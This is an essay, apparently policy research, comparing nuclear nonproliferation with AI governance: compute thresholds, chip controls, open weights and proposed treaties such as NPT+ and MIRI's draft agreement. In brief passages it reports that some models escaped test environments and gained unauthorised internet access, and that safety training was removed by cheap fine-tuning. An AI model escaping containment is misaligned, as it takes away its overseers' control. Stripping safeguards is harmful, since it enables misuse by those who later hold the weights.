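Evidence about nuclear weapons can guide AI policy only if we know how the two technologies are alike and how they differ. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history, strategy or institutions to draw lessons for AI governance. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, and found more in the reference lists of those works. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or were about extending existing agreements to military AI.

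These rules favour writers who find the comparison useful, so the review is a good guide to how scholars use the analogy but not to how many reject it. The restriction to English may also have left out some scholars in the countries most likely to end up in a lower tier.

The 43 works address four problems: how to handle a powerful technology in its early years, how rival states can compete without disaster, what international institutions could govern AI, and how a country should regulate safety at home. Critics often object that the comparison fails because AI is software with uses across the whole economy. Hatz replies that most of these scholars draw on nuclear history without looking for a policy to copy. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, study failed policies, and cite the radical plans of the 1940s to argue that governments could consider equally radical ones now.

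Scholars also draw lessons from differences between the technologies. Inspectors can measure uranium but cannot easily track copies of a computer program, so several scholars suggest that an agreement on AI should control computer chips instead. Ruling out one policy this way does not show that the alternative would work. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that nuclear history is a single case, so nobody can tell which of its features mattered and which were accidents.

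### Locking in a lead

Boudreaux and colleagues argue in the review that the failure of the Baruch Plan shows rivals will not see an agreement as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage.

The NPT complicates this lesson because it also locked in an advantage, yet nearly every state joined it. But the Baruch Plan would have kept the Soviet Union behind the United States during the transition, whereas the NPT put both superpowers in the upper tier. Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt that the major powers will reach a comparable agreement on AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

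An agreement that preserved an American lead over China would thus resemble the Baruch Plan, and China would probably refuse it. An agreement that put both countries in the upper tier would be more likely to succeed, but it would disadvantage other countries. Emery-Xu and colleagues, also in the review, acknowledge that a club of technologically advanced states could deepen global stratification. A division could also arise without any agreement. Winter-Levy and Leicht warn in *The AI Divide* (2026) that competition between the United States and China could leave most countries behind.

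### A threshold that moves

The NPT permanently limits its recognized nuclear-weapon states to those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. An AI agreement would need a different criterion, and most available criteria would become outdated as models improve.

The European Union already uses a computation threshold, though for safety regulation and not to restrict other countries. Gomes (2026) explains in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the EU presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. If developers learned each year to reach the same capability with a third as much computation, a model that needs 9 × 10²⁵ operations today would need 3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 10²⁵ after two. In the third year, a developer could build an equally capable model without exceeding the threshold.

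The regulator could lower the threshold each year to keep the same capability under control, but the rules would cover more developers each time. The gap between restricted and exempt states would also grow, because exempt states would keep improving while restricted states stayed at the same capability limit. The regulator could instead raise the threshold as the best models improve. Restricted states could then lawfully have every capability eventually, but they would always be behind exempt states. A rising threshold is easier to enforce and probably easier to accept, but it gives less protection against a capability that is dangerous whoever has it.

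Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, specialists in military technology, argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that nuclear weapons have a binary value, since even an old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. The value of AI increases gradually with performance, so a state with last year's model still has most of what that model could do when it was new.

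This makes a lower rank in an AI hierarchy less of a disadvantage than having no bomb in a nuclear one. It may also make a higher rank more valuable over time. A state with enough warheads to destroy its enemy gains little from more, but *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) lists advantages that do not plateau as one of the features that set AI apart. If that is right, the leading states would keep having a reason to move ahead, and being one step behind in a contest such as cyber warfare could matter a great deal.

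### What restraint would cost

Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. Countries can do without it, but AI has potential uses in almost every industry and public service, so a state that accepted limits on AI could give up much more.

Klyman and Piliero also think that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use. They treat enriching uranium to bomb grade and reprocessing spent fuel for plutonium as having no peaceful purpose. The line is less clear than that, since France reprocesses fuel for its power reactors. But a country can run reactors on imported fuel without enriching or reprocessing anything. Nobody has found a comparable way to separate the harmless uses of a general AI model from the harmful ones. Klyman and Piliero give the example of a system that helps chemists find new drugs and could also help a terrorist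 make a neurotoxin.

The nearest equivalent to imported reactor fuel is access to a foreign company's model over the internet. The customer gets the benefits while the company keeps the weights and can refuse dangerous requests. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. But he points out that cheap access does not give a country the ability to train a model, and that the country still has to send its data to a foreign provider.

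| How a state gets advanced AI | What it needs | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a foreign model over the internet | A connection and money | The provider or its government, at once |
| Runs downloaded weights at home | Chips and technical staff | Nobody can recall the weights, but chip suppliers can limit how widely it uses them |
| Trains its own frontier model | A very large number of advanced chips, energy and skilled researchers | Chip suppliers, gradually, as its chips become outdated |

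The table ranks states by how much independence they have, and many are already near the bottom, though no treaty put them there. Lehdonvirta and colleagues, whose work Gomes cites, found in 2024 that large public cloud companies had data centres in only 39 countries and offered GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, in 30 of them. The United States and China together had 49 cloud regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52.

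A limit on frontier training would have little immediate effect on most governments, since they cannot train a frontier model anyway. It would constrain the middle-sized powers that could, and then other countries as training became cheaper. The willing majority that Coe and Vaynman describe for the NPT is harder to imagine for AI, because a country benefits from using AI to improve medical research or public administration whatever its neighbours do. A limit on only specific dangerous capabilities would be more likely to win majority support.

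### Copies and companies

A state that obtains a model's weights can copy them without limit, while a state that steals a warhead has only one. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* quotes two experts who find "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world to the public release of a powerful AI model. Klyman and Piliero also think very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it.

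Safeguards built into a model don't solve this, because further training can remove them. In an experiment Gomes describes, Qi and colleagues removed a commercial model's safety training by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. They did the same to an open-weight model. A developer that releases a model's weights therefore cannot count on its protections against misuse to last once others have the weights.

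Sherman (2026) writes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have historically done far worse than controls on physical goods. According to Hatz's review, Toby Ord uses Soviet spying on the American bomb project to argue that important ideas in AI would leak even under security as strict as that project's, and that rival teams would stay close behind.

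Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* notes that knowledge of how to build a nuclear bomb soon leaked, yet only nine countries have one. A government with a bomb design still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, whereas one that has stolen an AI model's weights needs only chips to run them, and chips are much easier to buy. Leaks therefore matter more for AI, though a government that steals weights cannot as easily copy the ability to produce the next model.

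Nuclear technology and AI also differ in who owns them. In 2023, companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models and governments produced two, according to Klyman and Piliero. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Daalder argues that it makes no sense to let private companies hold a technology that some of their leaders compare to nuclear material. He wants governments to control AI as they control nuclear technology.

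Private ownership of AI could weaken a hierarchy of states or strengthen it. Companies earn more by selling to customers in many countries, and some release weights to attract users, so a poor state may be able to buy a capability it could never develop. But a company can refuse customers, and its home government can order it to. A government with leading AI companies on its territory might still not control their models the way it controls its warheads. Before joining a treaty, it would need laws that made its companies comply, whereas the NPT's nuclear powers were mostly making promises about what they owned.

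### How long the gap might last

If open-weight models follow the frontier closely, restricted states can obtain most capabilities after a short wait. Estimates of the delay vary with the method. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it put the average delay at about three months. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open ones, had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

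These averages cover different models and periods, so the drop from roughly a year to three months does not prove that the gap was closing that quickly. All three estimates also predate the strongest models of late 2026. Benchmarks may also understate the practical gap, because developers can tune models to do well on known tests and companies sometimes use better models internally than they have released. The estimates still support a delay of months, whereas most states have gone without the bomb for more than fifty years under the NPT.

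A short delay makes each advantage temporary but does not necessarily end the hierarchy. If the best models gain 12 points a year on some index and open models follow six months later, restricted states eventually get everything the leaders have today but always remain 6 points behind. A state that cares about medical research may find this tolerable, but one that fears a leader's cyber attacks may not, because its defences would always rely on models six months behind the leader's.

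The gap could also widen. If AI speeds up AI research and only the leading developers benefit, they might gain 36 points a year while the followers continue at 12. After one year the gap would grow from 6 points to 30, which the followers would need two and a half years to cover. Leaders could also stop releasing their best models, which would keep followers from studying or imitating them. The open-weight route depends on developers continuing to give away models that are expensive to train, and neither they nor their governments have promised that this will continue.

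Horowitz and Kahn concede part of this point, allowing that a breakthrough in superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like the bomb. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* defines artificial superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in every cognitive field. In June 2025, Horowitz and Kahn called the concept ambiguous and unproven and did not want to base policy on it. But a lasting hierarchy does not require superintelligence, only that the leaders' research accelerates faster than the followers can copy the results.

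Control of chips could have the same effect. Two states may have identical model weights, but the one with fifty times as many chips can run fifty times as many copies, for example to look for software flaws or do research. Downloading a model brings a state closer to the leaders in the quality of its AI but doesn't increase the number of copies it can run.

### The case against a nonproliferation model

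Horowitz and Kahn's main objection is that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which gives some countries access to materials for energy and denies it to others. A cartel works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Compute is the closest candidate in AI, but smugglers have moved advanced chips into China despite American controls, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Horowitz and Kahn also expect Chinese companies to eventually learn to make the chips they cannot buy.

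They think export controls have some use, because controls give the country that imposes them time before its competitors catch up. That country then has to decide how to use the time. But if free models are good enough for most business, military and criminal purposes, other states will have little reason to collect restricted chips, and controlling those chips will prevent little.

Klyman and Piliero accept more of the comparison. They agree that both technologies depend on a limited physical input, and they think governments could control who builds the most advanced models. But they are pessimistic about what happens once those models are built. In 2024 they wrote that many models just one generation behind the best were free to download.

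Both pairs of writers would rather regulate how states and companies use AI than who has it. Horowitz and Kahn recommend international standards bodies like the one for civil aviation. Klyman and Piliero cite a Cold War agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres at sea, and a 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. Such rules apply equally to everyone who accepts them, so they avoid formal tiers.

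They also depend on good faith or on being able to identify who broke them. American officials accused China of breaking the 2015 pledge within a few years. A promise between governments would also do little to stop a criminal with a downloaded model. And equal rules might not end inequality in who decides the rules. Klyman and Piliero themselves expect that the United States and China, which have most of the world's computing power, could decide between them what controls to place on advanced AI. The two states would then form an upper tier, even if the resulting rules were the same for all.

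A September 2026 essay in the American journal *Foreign Affairs* questions how well the nuclear nonproliferation regime worked. As translated in Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, it argues that superpower pressure and the cost of weapons programmes often did more than international institutions to keep states from getting the bomb. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early programmes under American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland did so largely because of cost. The regime could do very little to stop determined states that could withstand pressure, such as India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea.

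The essay also argues that AI is harder to govern than nuclear technology. Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”. Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea*, a Romanian summary, emphasises that models can be copied, transferred and adapted, whereas nuclear material can be tracked and accounted for. There has also been no AI event that made the danger real to the public as the bombing of Hiroshima did. Several companies have disclosed that their models escaped test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet, but these incidents have not caused large-scale harm and, according to the essay, are unlikely to produce lasting political pressure.

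This is a good argument against relying on a treaty and inspectors alone, but a weaker one against the nuclear precedent, because Coe and Vaynman also think that superpower pressure sustained the NPT. A regime that depends on pressure from leading states can still restrain many others for a long time, though it will do so unequally, as the treatment of India and Israel showed. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue instead that governments should first govern AI at home, which they consider both harder and more urgent than an international framework. That order would suit countries with leading AI companies better than countries with none, which could pass laws about foreign models but could not regulate how developers make them.

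### Could chips take the place of uranium?

Supporters of compute governance, the control of AI through access to chips, think these critics give up too soon. They argue that chips are physical, come from very few suppliers, and might be open to inspection. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips and depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands, while Nvidia in the United States dominates chip design. According to Hatz's review, Sastry and colleagues argue that this gives governments a way to control chips that they lack for data and algorithms.

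The reply to Horowitz and Kahn partly succeeds, because controls on an input can have an effect even if some of it can still be obtained. Gomes cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in about seven months. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be some 5,000 chips, enough to run strong models for many users but far fewer than the largest training clusters use. Chips also become outdated within several years, while plutonium remains usable for generations, so a state that loses its chip supplier falls behind even if it keeps every chip it has.

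Horowitz and Kahn's argument is stronger on how long the suppliers' advantage will last. The more often a government uses chips as leverage, the more reason other states have to build their own chip industry. Nuclear inspectors can also work with fixed quantities, since the IAEA treats about 8 kg of plutonium as enough for one bomb. Chips have no equivalent figure, because the number needed for a dangerous model depends on the algorithms and falls as they improve.

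The reply is weaker against Klyman and Piliero, because they already accept that compute is the part governments can control, and their concern is models that have already been trained. Sastry and colleagues admit that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Limiting chips would restrict how many copies of a model a state can run, but many harmful uses might need only a few.

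The *Foreign Affairs* essay's doubts about tracking AI apply more to weights than to chips. In another work that Hatz reviews, Mauricio Baker studied how governments verified nuclear arms control. He concluded that they might reduce the difficulties of verification for AI to a level they have handled before, if they focus on things they can check, such as chips, and develop the methods and institutions in time. But chips give off no radiation, so a hidden data centre may be harder to detect than hidden nuclear material.

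Gomes favours building checks into the chips. With a technique called attestation, a chip keeps a secret key in protected hardware and uses it to sign a record of its activity, such as how much computation a training run has used. An inspector can confirm the signature without seeing the model. This could be less intrusive than sending inspectors into a company's data centre, but it would not cover the many chips already sold without the feature, and a government would have to trust that the manufacturer had not added a hidden way in. Even checks that worked perfectly could not create the political will that the essay finds missing.

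Chip inspections would also have to reverse the NPT's practice of inspecting the lower tier most closely. According to Epoch AI data cited by Gomes, the United States has about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's GPU clusters, and China has about 15%. An AI regime that copied the NPT by exempting its two leading members from full inspection would leave roughly nine-tenths of that computing power unchecked. Inspecting the upper tier most closely would require the United States and China to accept a burden that the nuclear powers have never accepted.

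## Proposals for AI nonproliferation and the tiers they would create

Like the NPT's drafters, anyone drafting an AI agreement will need the consent of states that are ahead and want to stay ahead. The main proposals differ on who may develop the restricted capability, who must admit inspectors, who makes decisions, what other states receive, whether a state can move between tiers, and when the restrictions end. A proposal can treat states equally on one of these points and very unequally on another.

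### A club of major powers

The model that follows the NPT most closely is "NPT+", described in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024). A few major powers would form a club whose members would be allowed to develop transformative AI, meaning AI that could rapidly and irreversibly change an area of economic or social life. The members would keep the technology from spreading further, agree on norms for using it, and compensate the states they excluded.

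A club of leading AI states could restrict the technology through one country's export controls, an informal agreement among suppliers, or a treaty. The model for an informal agreement is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate their exports of weapons and related technology. Only a treaty needs the consent of the excluded states, so the other two methods could create two tiers without it. The NPT's founders, by contrast, had to offer non-nuclear states enough to win their signatures.

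The paper covers norms of use in less detail and does not list forbidden uses. It argues that norms are easier to maintain when few states have the technology, partly because the victim of a violation has few suspects. Members might need to disclose only their military doctrines, which rivals could study without learning how the systems work. Apart from that, members could develop AI much as they liked.

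Excluded states would care a great deal about those norms. A promise not to use advanced AI against them would correspond to the nuclear guarantees that Egypt and Nigeria sought in the 1960s but did not get. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such states may need security guarantees as well as economic help, to ease their fear of falling behind.

The economic help would come as development assistance, and the club could also offer access to AI through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model without obtaining its weights. A formal guarantee of this kind might persuade some weaker states to stop competing to build the technology.

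Powerful states should like NPT+ because it protects their lead and spares them intrusive inspection. They also have less to fear from cheating, since a tenth nuclear-armed state changes the balance of power far less than the first one did. But members could weaken the regime themselves, because their companies would want to sell to excluded countries and their governments would be tempted to overlook violations by friendly states. After the Cold War, the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement replaced the Western powers' strict export controls against the communist bloc, so a regime may be hardest to maintain when the danger seems to have passed.

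Such a club is more likely to make the world safer if its members have less reason to take risks as AI improves. This happened with nuclear weapons, because extra warheads came to add little and the superpowers could agree on limits. If a better AI system is always worth some extra risk, excluding other states reduces the number of states taking risks but does not make the remaining ones careful. A partly effective restriction could even add danger, because a state with few chips and serious enemies may skip safety precautions to keep up.

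Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that NPT+ would entrench the divide between great and small powers. If only some nations may have transformative AI, they write, "there is probably no way to avoid a stratified international system". They think guaranteed access to the economic benefits could soften the division, and note that economies of scale already leave small countries at the mercy of large ones, with or without a treaty. That is true, but a market-driven hierarchy can shift when costs fall, whereas under NPT+ governments would work to preserve the hierarchy. The paper sets out no procedure for other nations to join the permitted group and no date for dissolving it.

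### Control through chips

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on national power more than on a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The nonproliferation part of the strategy aims to keep AI that could be used as a weapon away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material, companies would guard model weights against theft, and developers would build in protections against misuse.

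This strategy does not require a legal class of privileged states, but the governments that control the chips would decide which buyers are trustworthy. A state they turned down would have no treaty article to cite. The American export rule of January 2025 made the tiers more explicit by sorting every country into one of three groups, as the Carnegie Endowment explains.

Under another part of the strategy, the strongest states would deter one another from trying to dominate AI by threatening to sabotage any attempt, through cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. Few governments could make that threat or withstand it. A state's tier would depend on its power, so it could move up only by becoming more powerful.

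*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a bargain backed by the same control over chips. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to common safety standards, share its benefits, and keep high-risk capabilities from nonmembers. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Most other states willing to accept these terms could join.

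All members would have to meet the same safety standards, and the states that gain most from AI would have to contribute to those that gain less. The two tiers would be members and nonmembers, and a state could join by accepting the rules. Members would assess one another's compliance, and experts from a central organisation might carry out inspections. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and models.

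Expulsion would be a serious threat to a small country that imports all its chips, but hardly one to the United States, whose companies design most of them. O'Keefe suggests that members may want procedures to check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states" but does not specify any. He also leaves open whether only democracies could join. If so, a non-democracy could meet every safety standard and still stay in the lower tier.

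### Equal bans and unequal powers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, has drafted a full agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid every party to train a new model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a limit below what some strong 2025 models used. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would require approval and monitoring. Smaller runs would need no permission.

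Parties would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to reach the lower training threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so an owner of unmonitored chips could not easily train a forbidden model. The draft would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable or chips more efficient, since better algorithms would otherwise undermine the thresholds.

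These prohibitions bind the United States and China as much as any other country, and those two would lose the most. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. No nuclear power accepted anything comparable under the NPT.

The draft is much less equal about who runs the agreement. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would appoint the head of a technical body and could veto its decisions. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every monitored training run in person, including runs in other states. Both governments would also receive all the information the technical body collected, unfiltered.

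Any party could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspected site, but the council would have to approve it by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Both countries would still have to admit inspectors to their declared data centres, so their exemption would be narrower than the nuclear powers' exemption from safeguards. The draft also permits less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres, and its drafters recognise that states may see this as unfair.

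Amendments would take effect once the council agreed on them. Other states could send recommendations and attend a review conference every three years, but could not block a change. This would matter most when deciding whether to end the ban. The drafters suggest lifting it after researchers have succeeded for years in keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, and when governments have ways to prevent misuse. If lifting the ban required an amendment, either council member could keep it in force indefinitely. If both agreed to lift it, no other state could block the decision, even though all states would face the danger.

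The parties would have equal enforcement rights but unequal means to use them. Any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project could take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes, as a last resort. The council would review whether an action was necessary and proportionate. Few states could destroy a foreign data centre, and the strongest of them would be judging their own actions.

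The agreement would also preserve an inequality in hardware and models, because a state without them when the ban began would find them hard to acquire while it lasted. Data centres could stay where they are, which would leave most of their computing power in the United States and China. Companies could keep running models they had trained before the agreement, but other parties would need the owner's permission to use a privately held model. Buying chip-making machines would require the council's unanimous approval, and the research ban would stop a latecomer from designing better chips.

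Leaving would also be harder and riskier than leaving the NPT. A party would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and it could still be attacked if it then pursued superintelligence. Selling AI chips to nonmembers would be prohibited by default. These terms might prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit, but dissatisfied states would lose withdrawal as a remedy.

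Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that no agreement can work without the United States and China, and that fewer decision-makers can respond faster. They expect it might later admit other states with significant power or special leverage over AI. In return for its powers, the council would pay the agreement's regular budget.

### Certifying jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme in which a state's standing would depend on how well it regulated AI at home. An International AI Organization would check each jurisdiction's rules and oversight against agreed minimum standards and certify the jurisdictions that met them. National regulators would deal with the companies, so a country with leading developers would not have to open their laboratories to an international agency.

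Civil aviation works in a similar way. A UN agency audits how well each state oversees its airlines and airports. If the American regulator finds that a country does not meet international standards, it can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States. For AI, participating governments would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified places, and might also withhold specialised chips from them.

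Trager and colleagues also suggest that a state might have to write these trade bans into its own law to be certified. Governments often fail to enforce international rules because each hopes that others will bear the burden. Under this requirement, they would have to act together to avoid enforcing the bans. It would also be harder to exempt a friendly state, as the nuclear exporters did for India in 2008.

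Poor countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, so they could be certified even if they lacked trained regulators. But trade bans give the most influence to governments with large markets. Even if the United States and Ghana had the same legal right to impose a ban, an American ban would hurt Ghana far more than a Ghanaian ban would hurt the United States.

The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so a government could keep its certificate while its army built systems that no foreign official ever examined. Every state would have this exemption for military AI, but only a few could make much use of it.

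### The proposals compared

| | NPT+ | *Superintelligence Strategy* | Chips for Peace | MIRI's agreement | Certified jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may develop the restricted capability? | Major powers in the club | No legal classes; rivals threaten to sabotage a bid for dominance | Members that meet safety standards | Nobody while the ban lasts | Civilian developers in certified states; military AI is outside the scheme |
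| Who is inspected? | Mostly trade with outsiders; little inspection of the club | Chip buyers; the strongest states spy on one another | All members | All parties, with less access to sensitive sites | Each state's system of oversight |
| Who decides? | The club | Each leading government | Members, with chip suppliers strongest | The United States and China, by consensus | A mixed board; large markets have most force |
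| What do other states receive? | Development help and access through APIs | No fixed entitlement | Access to models, computing capacity, training or cash | Monitored use of chips and existing AI | Market access and help with monitoring |
| Can a state change class? | No procedure | By gaining power | Yes, by joining and complying | It can join; the council decides whether to add a member | Yes, by earning a certificate |
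| When do the restrictions end? | No date | No date | No date | When the council judges development safe | No date |

MIRI's proposed agreement treats states most equally on who may build the dangerous technology, but it also gives two states the most control over all the others. The certification proposal is the easiest to qualify for, but it does not cover the military uses that excluded governments may fear most. Each of these inequalities has a possible remedy, but every remedy would require the leading states to give something up.

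### Entry by published criteria

Letting states enter the upper tier by meeting a list of conditions would remove one of the NPT's harshest features, a privileged class that no latecomer can join. The conditions should concern conduct, such as protecting weights, testing models for dangerous capabilities and admitting inspectors. If they concerned capability, a state could qualify by building what the regime was supposed to prevent. The NPT avoided this problem by using a fixed date, so India's 1974 test did not make it a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. MIRI's council might have the problem, because a country could improve its chances of a seat by first gaining leverage over AI.

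Admitting more states to the upper tier creates more places from which a dangerous model could leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each state in the tier has a 2% chance per year of having such a model stolen, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 4% with two states and about 18% with ten.

Stricter conditions would lower the chance for each state. They might also require security that only rich countries can afford, which would keep poorer states out of the upper tier even if they were legally allowed to join. O'Keefe's benefit-sharing or the monitoring service that Trager and colleagues propose could help poorer states qualify, at the leaders' expense.

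Leading states would object most to losing control over who joins. Under published criteria, they would have to admit a rival that qualified and reject a close ally that did not. They would probably insist on voting on each application, which would restore the discretion that the criteria are supposed to remove. An independent panel could decide instead, and leading states could submit evidence against an applicant, but they would have to trust the panel with their intelligence.

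### Inspecting the leading states

Inspection matters most where the most dangerous work is done. If the leading states admitted inspectors, other states could check that those leaders were following their safety rules and norms of use, and would have less reason to resent being inspected themselves.

Inspections could reveal too much. Inspectors can count missiles without weakening them, but a cyber weapon may become useless once an inspector learns how it works. States with weaker AI industries might also use inspections to steal technology. Trager and colleagues say some states are believed to have done this through the IAEA.

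Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that historical precedent does not support this remedy. They reviewed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. They do not count the ban on biological weapons, because its members already had nuclear weapons as a more useful deterrent and the treaty included no inspections. The Soviet Union violated that ban, and the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences when such defences began to look practical.

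MIRI's drafters respond by citing the nuclear treaties of the late Cold War. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of designated missile plants, weigh the vehicles that came out and sometimes X-ray them. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty led to hundreds of inspections within a few years. These treaties show that great powers will sometimes open military sites to a rival. But they mainly covered missiles and warheads that both sides already had in large numbers, whereas AI inspectors would be watching a technology whose next version might be worth much more than the last.

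Mutual inspection by the United States and China would also do little to reassure a third country that distrusts both. Inspectors from other states could work under the technical body, checking power use, network connections and declared workloads without seeing the weights. The United States and China might accept this more readily than inspections by each other, or they might worry that a friendly state's inspector would pass secrets to their rival.

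### Letting a privilege expire

In 1995 the non-nuclear states could not vote down the NPT's extension without endangering rules that protected them from their neighbours. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by setting an expiry date for the leading states' exemption but not for the restrictions. The exemption might lapse after ten years unless a majority of the restricted states renewed it. Those states could then demand progress as a condition of renewal without threatening to end the whole agreement.

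If the other states refused renewal, the leaders would have to accept the same limits as everyone else. A government whose defences by then depended on advanced AI would probably withdraw or ignore the vote. It might also hurry to build as much as possible before the deadline. Agreeing to a renewal clause would mean letting other states decide whether it could keep a major military advantage, a risk the nuclear powers never took.

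A milder version would put expiry dates on particular restrictions. A ban on selling a class of chip could end after three years unless the regime's technical staff showed that those chips still enabled a dangerous capability. This would help restricted states get older technology as the frontier moves, and leaders might accept it because they would keep their own systems. But if the evidence was unclear when the date arrived, a restriction could lapse and release harmful technology. Automatic expiry favours the restricted states because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep the restriction, while automatic extension favours the leaders.

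Ending the entire agreement on a fixed date would be riskier. Fearon's bargaining argument implies that states would have less to lose by cheating. As the date approached, each state would also have reason to prepare for a race with the others.

### Sharing decisions

Wider voting rights would address the second part of the NPT's inequality, which is unequal control over the rules. But Trager and colleagues list several ways to give powerful states extra influence, including votes weighted by economic size, permanent seats and decisions by consensus. They accept some loss of fairness because those states may otherwise refuse to take part. The IAEA also reserves board seats for the ten members with the most advanced nuclear technology.

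A double majority rule would protect both the leading states and the others by requiring a majority of each group to approve a change. In a regime with 5 leading states and 50 others, a change would need the votes of at least 3 leaders and 26 others. Neither group could impose a change on the other, and no single state could block one. Under an ordinary majority rule, 28 votes would be enough, so the others could overrule all five leaders. Under consensus, any one state could block a change.

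Such a rule would be slow, and AI regulators may need to act quickly when researchers discover a new danger. MIRI's draft lets the head of the technical body change some limits immediately for up to thirty days, after which the change lapses unless the council approves it. A fairer agreement could keep this thirty-day power but give the final decision to a double majority of all members.

Members also need evidence to vote sensibly, and some of it would reveal how to build or misuse a dangerous system. A small committee that included elected members from the restricted states could see the secret material and report to the other members. Leading states would still fear leaks. They might fear even more that the committee would see the same evidence and disagree with them, because they could no longer win an argument by saying that others did not know the facts.

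### Benefits by formula

The NPT did not specify how much civil nuclear help members would receive, but an AI agreement could set benefits by formula. For example, licensed developers might pay 2% of their revenue into a common fund, which would distribute the money by population and income. If their combined revenue were $200 billion a year, the fund would receive $4 billion. Payments would grow with revenue without further negotiation. Members could also receive computing time, as a fixed share of the capacity in monitored data centres.

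O'Keefe identifies the main risk, that a state might collect the benefits and then leave with them. How serious this is depends on the benefit.

| Benefit | What a state keeps if it leaves | How much independence it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a foreign model through an API | Nothing, once the provider closes the account | Very little |
| Reserved computing time abroad | Nothing but the results of past work | Little |
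| Cash | Whatever it has not spent | Some, if suppliers will sell to it |
| Chips on its own territory | Working chips, until they wear out or become outdated | Considerable |
| Model weights | A permanent copy | The most, if it also has chips |

The benefits that are safest for the leading states give the others the least independence. To protect countries that rely on a foreign API, the agreement could let the provider suspend access only after an independent body has found a breach of the safety rules. In an emergency, the provider could still close an account for a few days, provided the independent body reviewed the closure.

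O'Keefe wants the receiving states to lead in deciding what they need, since some of them feel that nuclear benefit-sharing fell short of what its founders promised. Cash may suit a country with few engineers, while another may want help adapting models to its languages. A formula can set the total value of the benefits and still let each recipient choose the form they take.

With automatic benefits, leading governments would spend money and, perhaps more important, lose influence, because aid helps a government win votes and contracts only if the government can withhold it. The companies would object to the levy, and a legislature could repeal it, so payments would be automatic only while the richest members kept obeying the formula. Putting several years' payments into the fund in advance would reduce the damage if a member broke its promise.

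### When the leaders might agree

Leading states are more likely to accept these remedies while they are unsure of staying ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this uncertainty to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing their place in society. A government that might lose an AI race has reason to protect the losers, but once it expects to win, it will prefer rules that limit who else can compete.

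One problem with early agreement is that nobody yet knows which capabilities will need restricting. States could settle the procedures first and the technical limits later, because entry rules, voting rights and a benefit formula do not depend on whether the threshold should be 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ operations.

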